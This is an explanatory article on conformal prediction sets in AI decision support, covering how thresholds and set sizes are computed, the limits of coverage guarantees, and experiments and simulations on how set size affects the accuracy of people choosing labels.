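# How the size of an AI prediction set affects the accuracy of expert decisions

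## What is a prediction set, and what decides its size?

A prediction set is a list of candidate answers that an AI model gives to a person who has to choose one. In the classification tasks covered here, each case, such as a photograph of a skin condition or a comment on a website, belongs to exactly one of several known categories (labels), and the person has to name the right one. A prediction set narrows the labels to a few, whereas an ordinary classifier gives only its best guess. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (Bellotti and Zhao, 2025) gives the example of a patient who has disease A, B, C or D. A conventional model predicts B, while a model that outputs sets returns B and D, so the doctor can order tests to distinguish between those two.

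Set size is the number of labels in the prediction set for one case. Coverage is the share of cases in which the set contains the true label. Larger sets raise coverage but give the person more labels to sort through. In experiments, the accuracy of final decisions tends to rise and then fall as the sets grow. Researchers usually call the person "the expert", although most experiments with people so far have recruited online workers for tasks that need no special training.

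### From probabilities to a set

Most of these experiments build their sets with conformal prediction, a method that Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their research group developed in the 1990s. The designer chooses a coverage level, 1 − α, where α is the tolerable share of sets that miss the true label, so 90% coverage means α = 0.1. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) describe the usual recipe in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*:

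1. Take a trained model that outputs a probability for every label, and score each label as one minus its probability. Likely labels score near 0 and unlikely ones near 1.
2. Collect n calibration cases, which have known answers and played no part in training. For each one, record the score of the true label only.
3. Sort these n scores from low to high and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. This score is the threshold.
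4. For a new case, keep every label whose score is at or below the threshold.

With 500 calibration cases and α = 0.1, step 3 gives 501 × 0.9 = 450.9, so the threshold is the 451st lowest score. The "n + 1" counts the new case along with the calibration cases. If the new case comes from the same source as the calibration cases, the score of its true label is equally likely to take any of the 501 positions in the combined ranking. The true label is in the set whenever its score is among the lowest 451, which has a probability of 451/501, or just over 90%. If no two scores tie, coverage exceeds 1 − α by at most 1/(n + 1).

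This argument holds even for a bad model, but the sets will be larger for the same coverage. Having too few calibration cases can also make the sets larger. With 20 cases and a coverage level of 96%, step 3 requires the 21st lowest of 20 scores, which doesn't exist, so the set has to include every label.

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.62, 0.21, 0.09, 0.05 and 0.03 to the five possible labels in a case, and that three increasingly high coverage levels give thresholds of 0.85, 0.93 and 0.96.

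| Label | Probability | Score | Threshold 0.85 | Threshold 0.93 | Threshold 0.96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.62 | 0.38 | in | in | in |
| B | 0.21 | 0.79 | in | in | in |
| C | 0.09 | 0.91 | out | in | in |
| D | 0.05 | 0.95 | out | out | in |
| E | 0.03 | 0.97 | out | out | out |

The sets hold two, three and four labels, and each contains the one before it. Conformal sets are always nested, because a higher coverage level can only raise the threshold, and a higher threshold can add labels but never remove them. The threshold is also always one of the calibration scores, so a given calibration set allows only a limited number of different systems. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) used this fact in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*. They calibrated on 120 images, worked out every set that any coverage level could produce for their other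 images, and collected human answers for all of them. Their data can therefore be used to measure accuracy across the whole range of coverage levels, whereas most experiments test one or two.

### Why size varies at one coverage level

Once the designer fixes the threshold, the size of each set depends on how the model spreads its probability over the labels. At a threshold of 0.85, a label needs a probability of at least 0.15 to enter the set. If the model puts 0.97 on one label, the set contains only that label. If it spreads its probability over five labels as 0.25, 0.22, 0.20, 0.18 and 0.15, the set contains all five.

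Set size is thus a rough measure of the model's uncertainty, and recent theory supports this use. Zhang and Bates (2026) proved in *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain* that when a model gains information about its cases, the average reduction in the size of its sets tracks a formal measure of how informative the addition is, up to error terms for calibration and the model's inaccuracy.

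A top-k list holds the k labels with the highest probabilities. Because k is the same for easy and hard cases, the list's size doesn't show how hard a case is. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) compared top-3 lists with conformal sets on three tasks, calibrating the conformal sets to the coverage that the top-3 lists had reached. The conformal sets averaged 1.68 labels for photographs of household objects, 2.49 for emotions in Reddit comments and 1.82 for types of named entity in Wikipedia sentences. Coverage was close but not identical. On the Reddit comments, the conformal sets contained the true label in 91.8% of test cases and the top-3 lists in 94.4%.

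Set size also depends on the model's accuracy. In *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction* (2020), Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues built sets at 90% coverage from nine image classifiers, on a benchmark with 1,000 labels. The sets averaged 2.00 labels for the most accurate classifier, whose first guess was right for 79% of images, and 5.05 labels for one whose first guess was right for 69%.

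The scoring rule also affects the size of the set. Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman (2016) showed in *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels* that if the model's probabilities are correct, a single cut-off on probability gives the smallest average set for a given coverage. However, according to Angelopoulos and Bates, this rule tends to cover hard groups of cases too rarely and easy ones too often. Several of the human experiments used a different rule, RAPS (regularised adaptive prediction sets), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in the 2020 paper. RAPS scores a label by adding up the probabilities from the most likely label down to that one, then adding a penalty for every place the label falls below a chosen rank. The penalty keeps long tails of unlikely labels out of the set. With one of the nine classifiers, it cut the average set from 10.4 labels to 2.11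 at the same coverage, while a list of fixed length needed about 2.6.

### Empty sets and full sets

The recipe can also return an empty set. In the example above, a threshold of 0.35 would exclude even label A. This happens when the designer asks for coverage below the accuracy of the model's first guess. Suppose the first guess is right in 95% of cases and the designer asks for 90% coverage. Coverage can't be much above 90%, so some sets must leave out a true label that the model ranked first. Those sets are empty, because a set that excludes the top-ranked label also excludes all the others.

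An empty set cannot contain the true label, so designers usually replace it. Sadinle and colleagues suggest either using an ordinary classifier's best guess or gradually relaxing the cut-offs until every case has at least one label. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez let people choose from all the labels whenever a set was empty. Such choices affect the accuracy measured in an experiment at low coverage levels.

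The opposite extreme is the trivial set, which contains every label. It has perfect coverage but gives no help. In *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction*, Straitouri, Wang and colleagues (2022) started from the requirement that a support system should never make experts less accurate than they are alone. They pointed out that a system that always lists every label meets this requirement. High coverage therefore helps experts little unless the sets are also reasonably small.

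### Coverage is an average

The conformal guarantee applies to average coverage across all cases, so coverage can be much lower for some groups. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a population in which 90% of people belong to group A and 10% to group B. If the sets always contain the true label for group A and never for group B, coverage is still exactly 90%.

The guarantee also does not hold separately for each set size. Angelopoulos and colleagues checked this for sets with 90% coverage overall. Without the RAPS penalty, sets of more than 100 labels contained the true label 97% of the time, and sets of at most one label contained it 88% of the time. A heavy penalty reversed the order, with 93% for the smallest sets and 83% for sets of four to six labels. A large set may therefore contain the true label more or less often than the stated level, depending on a setting that the person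 never sees.

No method can fully remove this limitation, because exact guarantees for each individual case are impossible without assumptions about the data. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) start from this known result in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* and look for weaker guarantees that are achievable. Sadinle and colleagues explain that when the inputs are continuous measurements, a method that guaranteed coverage for every individual case, whatever the data, would have to return all the labels.

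People often read the guarantee as a statement about the case in front of them. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, found this error in applied papers and compare it to the common misreading of confidence intervals. Bellotti and Zhao make the same error when they describe their example as a 95% probability that this patient has B or D. It also appears in an experiment by Cresswell and colleagues. In their Reddit task, a line above each conformal set gave a 92% probability that the answer was on the list, whether the list had one answer or several. That figure was accurate as an average over all the comments but could be far off for any one of them, which matters when judging whether participants trusted the sets too much.

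The random choice of calibration cases also adds some error. Angelopoulos and Bates calculate that with 1,000 calibration cases and a target coverage of 90%, a system's actual coverage will typically lie between 88% and 92%. Their formula gives a range of roughly 85% to 95% for 120 cases, the number that Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez used.

All of this assumes that new cases resemble the calibration cases. The technical condition is exchangeability, which means that shuffling the old and new cases together would leave their statistical pattern unchanged. It fails when the population changes. Bellotti and Zhao mention a credit model built on older, mostly male card holders and then used for younger applicants, a larger share of whom are women. It can also fail in experiments. Cresswell and colleagues object that Babbar, Bhatt and Weller picked the images by hand in a 2022 experiment, so the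 stated coverage no longer applied to what participants saw.

Recalibrating on cases from the new population restores the guarantee but can make the sets larger. When Angelopoulos and colleagues recalibrated one classifier on a harder collection of photographs, coverage stayed at 90% but the average set grew from 2.11 labels to 5.69.

### Strict and advisory use

A designer also has to decide whether the person may choose a label outside the set. The person must pick from the set under strict use, but under advisory use they see it and may give any answer.

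Straitouri and colleagues argue for strict use. An advisory system helps only people who can judge well when to ignore it, and earlier research had found no reliable way to give people that judgment. Strict use removes the need for it. It also makes one kind of error predictable, because the answer is always wrong when the set omits the true label. A system with 90% coverage therefore cannot produce more than 90% accuracy. The designer can then weigh those forced errors against the difficulty of choosing from a longer list. Straitouri and colleagues compare strict use to aircraft systems that restrict what a pilot can do in normal operation, and they accept that an expert should be able to switch the system off in extreme circumstances.

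Cresswell and colleagues chose advisory use. Their participants saw all possible labels on screen, with the suggested ones listed above them, and could pick any. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez tested both arrangements, and their advisory version added an "Other" option that let people choose from the remaining labels. Under advisory use, coverage no longer caps accuracy, and the adoption rate, which is the share of answers that people take from the set, also matters.

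The two arrangements also suit different habits. Hullman and colleagues report that some participants in an image-labelling study formed their own judgement first, then checked whether it was on the list, while others used the list from the start to narrow their options. Strict use changes little for the second group, but people in the first group must give up their answer if it isn't on the list, which causes an error when that answer was right.

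## How does accuracy change as the sets grow?

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez made the largest direct measurement in a study posted in 2023 and published in 2024. They recruited 2,751 people online and collected 194,407 answers, about 71 per person. For each answer, a participant looked at a photograph under heavy visual noise and decided which of 16 everyday categories it belonged to, such as bear, bicycle, knife or truck. The 1,200 photographs came from earlier research by Mark Steyvers and colleagues, who had prepared each one at four noise levels. This study used the second noisiest version.

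The sets came from VGG-19, a 2014 network design that Steyvers and colleagues had fine-tuned on the noisy images. Its top prediction was correct for 84.8% of the images, while people working alone were correct for 76.0%. Although the participants are called experts, the task only requires recognizing common animals and objects, such as bears and bicycles. The classifier is also weak by current standards. The results are therefore better evidence about how people use prediction sets than about any system a designer would build today.

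### Every possible set for every image

Sixteen labels can form 65,535 different non-empty sets, far too many to test on people. Because conformal sets are nested, only 16 of these can appear for a given image, so Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez could collect answers for all of them. *Should I stay or should I show?* (Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the advisory version, 16 different people saw each image, each with a set of a different size.

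To find the accuracy at 90% coverage, one can work out which set each image would get, look up the answers people gave when shown that set, and average their accuracy. The data also make it possible to compare small and large sets for the same image, whereas in ordinary use the large sets go mostly to images that are difficult for the model.

With 120 calibration images, however, only the six highest calibration scores can serve as thresholds for coverage levels from 95% up to the point where every set is full. A few unusual calibration images could therefore shift the part of the curve where the sets grow fastest.

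These data give two curves that are easy to confuse, one of accuracy given inclusion against set size and one of assisted accuracy against the coverage level. Only assisted accuracy rises and then falls.

### Accuracy given inclusion against set size

Accuracy given inclusion counts only the cases in which the set contains the true label, so it measures how well people choose when the right choice is available. Under strict use, the definitions determine both ends of the curve. Accuracy is 100% when the set contains only the true label, because people can choose nothing else. It is the unaided 76.0% when the set contains all 16 labels, because such a set rules nothing out. Accuracy therefore has to fall overall as the sets grow, but the experiment could still show how it changes between these two sizes and whether it falls for every kind of image.

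Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez grouped the images by difficulty. When the set included the correct label, accuracy fell as the sets grew, except on easy images, where it stayed near its maximum at every set size. Extra labels do little harm if people can recognise the object without help.

The grouping matters because the curve includes different images at different set sizes. At size one, it includes only the images for which the classifier's first guess was right. At size 16, it includes all of them, even those for which the classifier ranked the true label near the bottom, and people may well find these images harder too. Without the grouping, some of the decline in accuracy could come from this change in images.

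The difficulty ratings come from the same answers as the curve. An image that happened to be shown to careless participants would be rated as hard, so the gap between easy and hard groups probably looks larger than it is. Reusing the answers would not by itself make accuracy rise or fall with set size within a group, as long as answers at every set size counted equally towards the rating.

### Assisted accuracy against coverage level

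Assisted accuracy counts every case, including those where the set omits the true label. Under strict use with no empty sets, it equals coverage multiplied by accuracy given inclusion, so it can rise with coverage even as accuracy given inclusion falls. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez found that assisted accuracy rose to a peak as the coverage level increased, then fell back towards unaided accuracy.

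At 100% coverage, every set lists all 16 labels, so the sets give no help and people get 76.0% right. Lowering the coverage level slightly removes the labels that the classifier ranks as least likely. Most of these are wrong, including some that people would otherwise have picked. A few are correct, and under strict use, removing a correct label guarantees an error. Near 100% coverage, this happens rarely, so accuracy improves as coverage falls. As coverage falls further, these errors begin to outnumber the mistakes that the shorter sets prevent, and accuracy declines.

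When the coverage level falls close to the classifier's own accuracy of 84.8%, most sets hold a single label, and people under strict use mostly repeat the classifier's answer. At lower levels, empty sets become common. Once the threshold drops below 0.5, a label needs a probability above 0.5 to enter a set, so no set can hold two labels, and any image with no label that probable gets an empty set.

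People in this study could choose any label when a set was empty. At low coverage levels, the classifier therefore determines the label for the images where its confidence is highest, and people label the rest without help. As the coverage level approaches zero, all the sets become empty and accuracy returns to 76.0%.

The fall at the low end thus comes from the rule for empty sets and isn't evidence of how people use short lists. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (De Toni, Okati and colleagues, 2024) avoids empty sets in its simulations by always keeping the most probable label. Under that rule, the lowest coverage levels would give a single label for every image, and accuracy under strict use would level off at the classifier's 84.8%. Accuracy under strict use normally can't exceed coverage, but it can when people choose freely because the set is empty. At zero coverage,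 people in this study would still get about three quarters of the images right.

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez found lower accuracy under advisory use than under strict use, because people rejected a correct label on the list more often than they found a correct label that wasn't on it.

### How high is the peak, and where is it?

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez mark the peak on a graph but don't give numbers for its height or position. Later papers that reuse the images allow a closer estimate.

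Giacchetta and colleagues used the answers from the advisory version to calculate accuracy at three coverage levels. Their unaided accuracy figure comes from the earlier study by Steyvers and colleagues, in which 145 people labelled the same images without seeing any sets. This figure is slightly higher than the 76.0% that Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez report.

| Coverage level | Average set size | Singletons | Full sets (of 1,200) | Accuracy under advisory use |
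|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.64 | 67.0% | 2 | about 85.5% |
| 98% | 3.75 | 61.3% | 169 | about 80.5% |
| 99% | 6.05 | 55.3% | 387 | about 80.5% |
| No set shown | – | – | – | 77.2% |

Raising the coverage level from 95% to 98% removed more than half of the benefit, so accuracy under advisory use must peak below 98%. It could peak below 95%, the lowest level in the table.

The average set size poorly describes the sets people saw. At 99% coverage the average is about six labels, but only three of the 1,200 images had a set of exactly six. More than half had a single label, and almost a third had all 16. Higher coverage left most single-label sets unchanged and turned many of the others into full sets, which give people no help.

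Giacchetta and colleagues calculated these accuracy figures from a small sample of 240 held-out images, a fifth of the total, with one answer per image at each set size. The drop from 85.5% to 80.5% is about 12 fewer correct answers. Chance matters less here than in a comparison of two separate groups of people, because an image whose set is the same at both levels contributes the same answer to both, so the whole drop comes from images whose sets grew.

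The available numbers for strict use come from simulated people. De Toni and colleagues modelled a person who picks each label on the list with probability proportional to how often real people, working alone, had given that label to images of the same true category. They then searched for the coverage level that gave the highest accuracy at each of the four noise levels. The table shows their results for the scoring rule that Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez used.

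| Noise level | Unaided accuracy | Classifier accuracy | Highest simulated accuracy | Coverage at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 90.0% | 90.0% | 95.7% | 97.7% |
| 95 | 85.9% | 89.5% | 94.6% | 97.2% |
| 110 | 77.1% | 85.7% | 91.9% | 96.2% |
| 125 | 60.3% | 79.2% | 86.0% | 92.3% |

The row for noise level 110 uses the same images as the human study. In the simulation, as the images get harder, the best coverage level falls and the improvement over unaided accuracy grows from about 6 percentage points to about 26. At every noise level, simulated people using prediction sets are more accurate than either unaided people or the classifier alone.

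The true peak accuracy at noise level 110 is probably below 91.9%. De Toni and colleagues compared their simulated people with the real participants and found that the simulation tends to overestimate accuracy, although it follows the same trend across coverage levels. They also chose the best coverage level on the same test images they used to report accuracy, which slightly favours the method. The best available estimate of the peak's position is a coverage of about 96%.

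These papers all use the same photographs and the same classifier, so their agreement is weaker support than it may seem. None of them shows that accuracy would peak at the same set size, or at all, on a different task.

### The monotonicity assumption

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez assume that removing wrong labels from a prediction set never makes experts less accurate. They use this assumption to find the best coverage level without testing every set on many people. It can apply to experts on average or to each expert individually.

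The average form, which they call interventional monotonicity, concerns the probability that people succeed. Take an image and two of its nested sets, S and T, where T contains every label in S and both contain the true label. The assumption is then:

P(correct answer when shown S) ≥ P(correct answer when shown T)

The person-by-person form, counterfactual monotonicity, is stricter. It requires that anyone who would succeed with T would also have succeeded with S, with everything else about the person and the situation unchanged.

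Suppose 80 out of 100 people would label an image correctly when choosing from a list of two labels, and 70 would when choosing from a list of five. The average form holds, but the person-by-person form holds only if all 70 are among the 80. It fails if, for example, 65 people would succeed with either list, 15 only with the short one and 5 only with the long one. Those 5 people might need to see a third label before they notice what is wrong with the second. The totals are 80 and 70 in both cases, so comparing group averages cannot distinguish them.

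Asking the same person twice doesn't solve the problem, because by the second time they have already seen the image and given an answer. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024), a later paper that uses the same data, therefore treats the average form as testable by experiment and the person-by-person form as impossible to verify.

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez tested the average form of the assumption with the comparison described above, which measures accuracy at each set size when the set includes the correct answer, within groups of images of similar difficulty. Accuracy fell with set size on harder images and stayed flat on easy ones. Both results fit the assumption, which allows accuracy to stay the same. But the assumption applies to every image, so a test on groups could miss a few exceptions. The study has only about ten answers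 for each combination of image and set size, too few to detect them.

In the 2024 paper on harm, a person counts as harmed if they would have been right alone but are wrong with the set. Under the person-by-person form, this happens only when the set omits the true label, so researchers can calculate the rate of harm from unaided answers and the sets. Under the average form, they can only place the rate between two bounds, which are often far apart.

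Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez's method relies on the person-by-person form, which nobody can check. If someone picks the right label from a list of five, the method records a success for every shorter list that still contains that label. If they pick a wrong one, it records a failure for every longer list. Under strict use, a list that omits the true label guarantees an error, so the method can record that failure without asking anyone. Each answer therefore provides information about many coverage levels. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez proved that this method gives an exponential improvement in regret, the accuracy lost while searching for the best level, over standard trial-and-error algorithms, which learn about one level at a time.

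They also tested this search when the assumption is false, by shuffling the recorded outcomes so that success no longer followed set size in a regular way. Even when they shuffled the outcomes for every image, the coverage level the search chose gave accuracy only 3.8% lower than the best one. This is evidence that the search tolerates violations, but it does not show whether real people satisfy the assumption. A designer who only wants a good coverage level may find that loss acceptable. The result does not show that estimates of harm are equally tolerant, because they depend directly on what each person would have answered with a different list.

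## Why is the most accurate coverage level usually not the highest?

Under strict use with no empty sets, the accuracy of the final decisions is the product of two factors:

assisted accuracy = coverage × accuracy given inclusion

If the sets contain the true label in 92% of cases, and people pick it in 95% of those, they get 0.92 × 0.95, or about 87%, of all cases right. They always get the other 8% of cases wrong, because they must choose from a set that doesn't contain the true label. If the sets were only advisory, people would get some of those cases right, and the formula would need a second term.

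Raising the coverage level makes the prediction set more likely to contain the correct answer, but it usually makes the expert less likely to pick that answer when the set contains it. The conformal guarantee applies only to the first probability, and it holds equally well at 80%, 95% and 99%. A designer who picks 95% because it is customary in statistics has not accounted for how well the expert will choose from the resulting sets.

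### When does a larger set pay?

Suppose a designer raises the coverage level, so that coverage goes up from c to c′ and accuracy given inclusion goes down from g to g′. Assisted accuracy improves if c′g′ is greater than cg, which is the same as:

c′/c > g/g′

For small changes, raising coverage improves overall accuracy only if the relative gain in coverage exceeds the relative loss in accuracy given inclusion. Going from 92% to 95% coverage is a relative gain of 3.3%, because 95/92 = 1.033.

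This condition gets harder to meet as coverage rises. At 95% coverage, the prediction set omits the true label in only 5% of cases. If raising coverage to 100% makes people more than 5% less accurate, in relative terms, when the set contains the true label, assisted accuracy falls. The last few points of coverage also require the most extra labels, because they come from cases in which the classifier gave the true label a very low probability. This is why the average set grew so quickly above 95% coverage on the noisy photographs in the 2,751-person study.

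The highest coverage level would be best for people who choose just as well from a longer list. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (Ding, Fermanian and Salmon, 2025) simulates such a person, who always recognises the true label if it is in the set. That person's accuracy equals coverage, whatever the set size. The paper also simulates a person who picks at random from the set. When the set contains the true label, this person is right half the time with two labels and a third of the time with three.

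The random picker does best with a single label. A list of k labels contains the true label at most k times as often as the top label alone is correct, provided that no lower-ranked label is right more often than the top one. When the list does contain the true label, the picker has only a 1 in k chance of choosing it. Ding and colleagues also simulated people who recognise the true label in some cases and guess in the rest. They point out that their simulations don't account for the effort of searching a long list.

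### A model of how people choose

To find the best coverage level without testing every level on people, a designer has to predict how accurately people would choose from sets they have never seen. Straitouri and colleagues made these predictions with the multinomial logit model, a standard model of how people choose among options. For each true label, the model assigns a weight to every possible label. The predicted chance that a person picks the true label is its weight divided by the total weight of the labels in the set.

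The weights come from people's unaided answers. Suppose people looking at pictures of dogs answer "dog" 70% of the time, "cat" 20% and "bear" 10%. The weights are then 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If the set contains only dog and cat, the model predicts that 0.7/0.9, or 78%, will answer correctly. If it contains only dog and bear, the model predicts 0.7/0.8, or 88%, because the set leaves out the more common wrong answer. With all three labels, the prediction is 70%, the same as without a set. The only data the model needs about people is a confusion matrix, a table of how often they give each answer for each true label.

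Straitouri and colleagues estimate assisted accuracy at a given coverage level by averaging scores over a sample of cases with known answers. A case scores zero if its prediction set omits the true label. Otherwise, its score is the model's predicted chance that the expert chooses correctly. Because m calibration cases allow at most m different thresholds, the researchers can calculate the estimate for every threshold and keep the one with the highest estimate.

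The mathematical guarantee for this search is loose. With 1,200 cases and 90% confidence, each estimate has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, and the chosen level could be up to about 12.5 points less accurate than the best one. But in the paper's simulations, the chosen level's accuracy was very close to the best.

The usual conformal guarantee doesn't apply when the designer searches for the most accurate level, because the search uses the calibration cases and the guarantee holds only if α is fixed without looking at them. Straitouri and colleagues rely instead on a guarantee for large calibration sets, under which coverage is close to its target with high probability. When they repeated the procedure on 100 random splits of the data, the chosen level varied little, and actual coverage was close to the target and usually above it.

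### A worked example

Suppose there are ten labels and every case gets a set of the same size. Coverage is 80% with one label, 92% with two, 95% with three, 98% with five and 100% with all ten. Without a set, one expert is right 70% of the time and another is right 90% of the time. Both spread their errors evenly over the nine wrong labels, so each wrong label has a weight of 0.3/9 = 0.033 for the weaker expert and 0.1/9 = 0.011 for the stronger one.

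When a two-label set includes the correct label, the weaker expert chooses it with probability 0.7/(0.7 + 0.033) = 0.955. Multiplying by the coverage of 0.92 gives an assisted accuracy of 0.878. The table gives the results for all five set sizes.

| Set size | Coverage | 70% expert: accuracy given inclusion | 70% expert: assisted accuracy | 90% expert: accuracy given inclusion | 90% expert: assisted accuracy |
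|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.000 | 0.800 | 1.000 | 0.800 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.955 | **0.878** | 0.988 | 0.909 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.913 | 0.867 | 0.976 | 0.927 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.840 | 0.823 | 0.953 | **0.934** |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.900 | 0.900 |

Two labels are best for the weaker expert. Five are best for the stronger one, though only narrowly: 0.9339 compared with 0.9271 for three.

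Going from two labels to three makes the weaker expert less accurate and the stronger expert more accurate. Out of 1,000 cases, the third label brings the true label into 30 more sets. The weaker expert gets about 27 of those right but makes about 38 new mistakes among the 920 cases whose sets already contained the true label. The stronger expert gets about 29 of the 30 right and makes only 11 new mistakes. The third label raises coverage to 95%. Coverage would have to rise above 96.2% to improve the weaker expert's accuracy, but only above 93.1% to improve the stronger expert's.

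With evenly spread errors, there is a simple rule for when to stop. Let w be the weight of the true label divided by the weight of a wrong one, which is 21 for the weaker expert and 81 for the stronger. If a set of s labels has coverage c, and one more label would add p to it, the extra label pays when:

p × (w + s − 1) > c

If each label adds no more coverage than the one before, the left side minus the right side never increases as the set grows. Once adding a label doesn't improve accuracy, adding more won't either, so accuracy has a single peak.

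This result depends on the even spread of errors. Suppose all the weaker expert's mistakes involve one look-alike, which appears in every set of two or more labels that contains the true label. Accuracy given inclusion is then 70% for all of those sets. Assisted accuracy falls from 0.80 with one label to 0.64 with two, then rises slowly to 0.70 with all ten. The best set size drops from two to one, even though the expert's unaided accuracy and the classifier's coverage have not changed.

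### Simulated experts

Straitouri and colleagues ran the same kind of calculation with conformal sets, which vary in size from case to case. They generated artificial classification tasks with ten labels and adjusted the difficulty so that a simple classifier was right 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the time. They then simulated experts with the same four levels of unaided accuracy, using the logit model to generate the experts' choices. The table shows assisted accuracy at the coverage level they selected by search.

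| Unaided accuracy | Classifier 30% | Classifier 50% | Classifier 70% | Classifier 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 41% | 58% | 75% | 91% |
| 50% | 55% | 68% | 80% | 93% |
| 70% | 72% | 79% | 87% | 95% |
| 90% | 90% | 91% | 95% | 98% |

The sets help most when the expert and the classifier are about equally accurate. When both are right 70% of the time, the expert reaches 87% with the sets. When one is much more accurate than the other, the expert using the sets does only slightly better than the more accurate of the two. For example, an expert who is right 90% of the time shows no gain, after rounding, with a classifier that is right 30% of the time.

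No simulated expert does worse with the prediction sets than without them, but the model largely guarantees this. In the model, removing a wrong label never lowers accuracy, and an expert shown every label is as accurate as one working unaided. A search that finds no useful coverage level can always fall back on near-complete coverage.

In these simulations, as α increased and the sets shrank, accuracy rose to a single peak and then declined. For better experts, the peak came at a lower α, which means higher coverage and larger sets. The best top-k lists were also longer for better experts.

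Later simulations by De Toni and colleagues show how much the best coverage level can vary. The table gives their results for a classifier that is right in 70% of cases, paired with four simulated experts on a ten-label task.

| Unaided accuracy | Coverage at the most accurate level | Assisted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 69.3% | 90.8% | 79.9% |
| 64.4% | 89.7% | 77.4% |
| 54.0% | 82.3% | 73.7% |
| 38.2% | 75.0% | 71.4% |

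For the weakest expert, the best coverage level is only 5 points above the classifier's own accuracy, so the sets give that expert few options. Even for the strongest expert, the best level is well below 95%. The best level therefore depends on the expert who will use the system as well as on the classifier.

In the 2022 simulations, tasks with more labels gave larger gains. When the expert and the classifier were each right half the time, assisted accuracy was 68% with ten labels, 80% with 50 and 83% with 100. The simulated experts spread their errors almost evenly across the wrong labels, so with 100 labels, a short set excluded nearly all the wrong answers they would otherwise have given. Gains on real tasks would probably be smaller, because people tend to confuse labels that look alike, and a classifier is likely to put those same labels in the set.

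Straitouri and colleagues also used real human answers from CIFAR-10H, a collection of 10,000 photographs in ten categories with about 50 unaided answers per photograph. They estimated the confusion matrix from these answers and paired the resulting simulated expert with three existing image classifiers. Unaided accuracy was 94.7%.

| Classifier | Classifier alone | Expert with the best top-k list | Expert with conformal sets |
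|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | 92.8% | 96.7% | 98.7% |
| PreResNet-110 | 94.4% | 97.2% | 98.9% |
| DenseNet | 96.4% | 98.0% | 99.0% |

The conformal sets cut the error rate from 5.3% to between 1.0% and 1.3% and beat the best fixed-length list with every classifier. They averaged close to one label and grew only when the classifier's prediction was uncertain.

No person used the system in any of these tests. People had labelled the photographs without help, and the logit model predicted what they would have chosen from each set. The same model selected the coverage level, so the tests could not reveal whether an error in the model had led to a poor choice of level.

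One of Straitouri and colleagues' own checks suggests that the model overestimated assisted accuracy. They divided the images into easy, medium and hard, according to how often people labelled them correctly, and gave each group its own confusion matrix. Assisted accuracy was then 98.1%, 98.3% and 98.7% for the three classifiers. That is still well above 94.7%, but with ResNet-110 the error rate rose by almost half, from 1.3% to 1.9%. This is probably because a single matrix spreads people's mistakes across all images with the same true label. If people make most of their mistakes on hard images, and those images also get larger sets, the single matrix underestimates how often people err when choosing from large sets.

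### Does the rest of the set matter?

The logit model assumes that the relative appeal of two labels does not depend on what else is in the set. Economists call this the independence of irrelevant alternatives. In the dog-picture example, people choose "dog" seven times as often as "bear", and in the model that ratio stays the same whether or not "cat" is available. When "cat" is missing, the people who would have chosen it split between "dog" and "bear" in the same ratio, so most of them switch to the right answer.

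People who mistake a dog for a cat might not choose as assumed, because they may have noticed something about the picture that makes "bear" the next most plausible answer. Straitouri and colleagues acknowledge that people's choices appear to break the assumption in many experiments.

To test what would happen if the logit model failed, the researchers moved some of the weight of the wrong labels left out of the set onto the wrong labels still in it. A setting p controlled how much moved. At p = 0, the logit model holds exactly. At p = 1, all the weight moves, so any set with at least two labels leaves people exactly as likely to be wrong as they were unaided, and only sets with a single label help.

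On the CIFAR-10H images, the simulated expert still did better with the sets than without them at p = 1. The classifiers were accurate enough that many sets contained only the true label. Straitouri and colleagues report that the method was also robust on the artificial tasks.

The size of this effect depends on how the sets vary. In the worked example, where every case gets the same number of labels, moving all the missing labels' weight to the wrong label gives the weaker expert the same accuracy as the single look-alike does: 0.80 with one label, 0.64 with two and 0.70 with ten. The best set size changes well before that, because a two-label set is no better than a singleton once about 27% of the weight has moved. Conformal sets are less exposed because they are singletons where the classifier is confident and longer only in other cases.

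In the simulation, even at p = 1, people who see the true label in a set are as accurate as they would be unaided. The test therefore can't show how the method would perform if a set made the choice harder than having no help.

### Learning the level from real answers

A designer can avoid these assumptions by testing coverage levels on people. No general theory can replace this testing, because how often people choose the right answer when the set contains it depends on the strategy they adopt, and, as Hullman and colleagues argue, the best way to use a conformal set is underdefined.

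Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez compared the logit model with two search methods that learn from real answers. The first, described earlier, uses each answer to fill in results for many levels. It starts with the middle of the 120 possible levels, then tries the middle of those still without a result, and has a result for every level after about seven answers. It then repeats this, discarding any level that is clearly less accurate than another. The second method always tries the level whose accuracy could plausibly be the highest.

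Both methods found levels at which people were more accurate than at the level the logit model chose. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez show the difference on a graph but don't give its size. The comparison used real people's answers under strict use, so it is the most direct evidence on whether the model picks the right level.

The logit model's tendency to overestimate accuracy does not fully explain this result. If it overestimated by the same proportion at every level, the level it ranked first would still be the best one. Either the proportion varies between levels, or the sample was too small to distinguish levels with similar accuracy.

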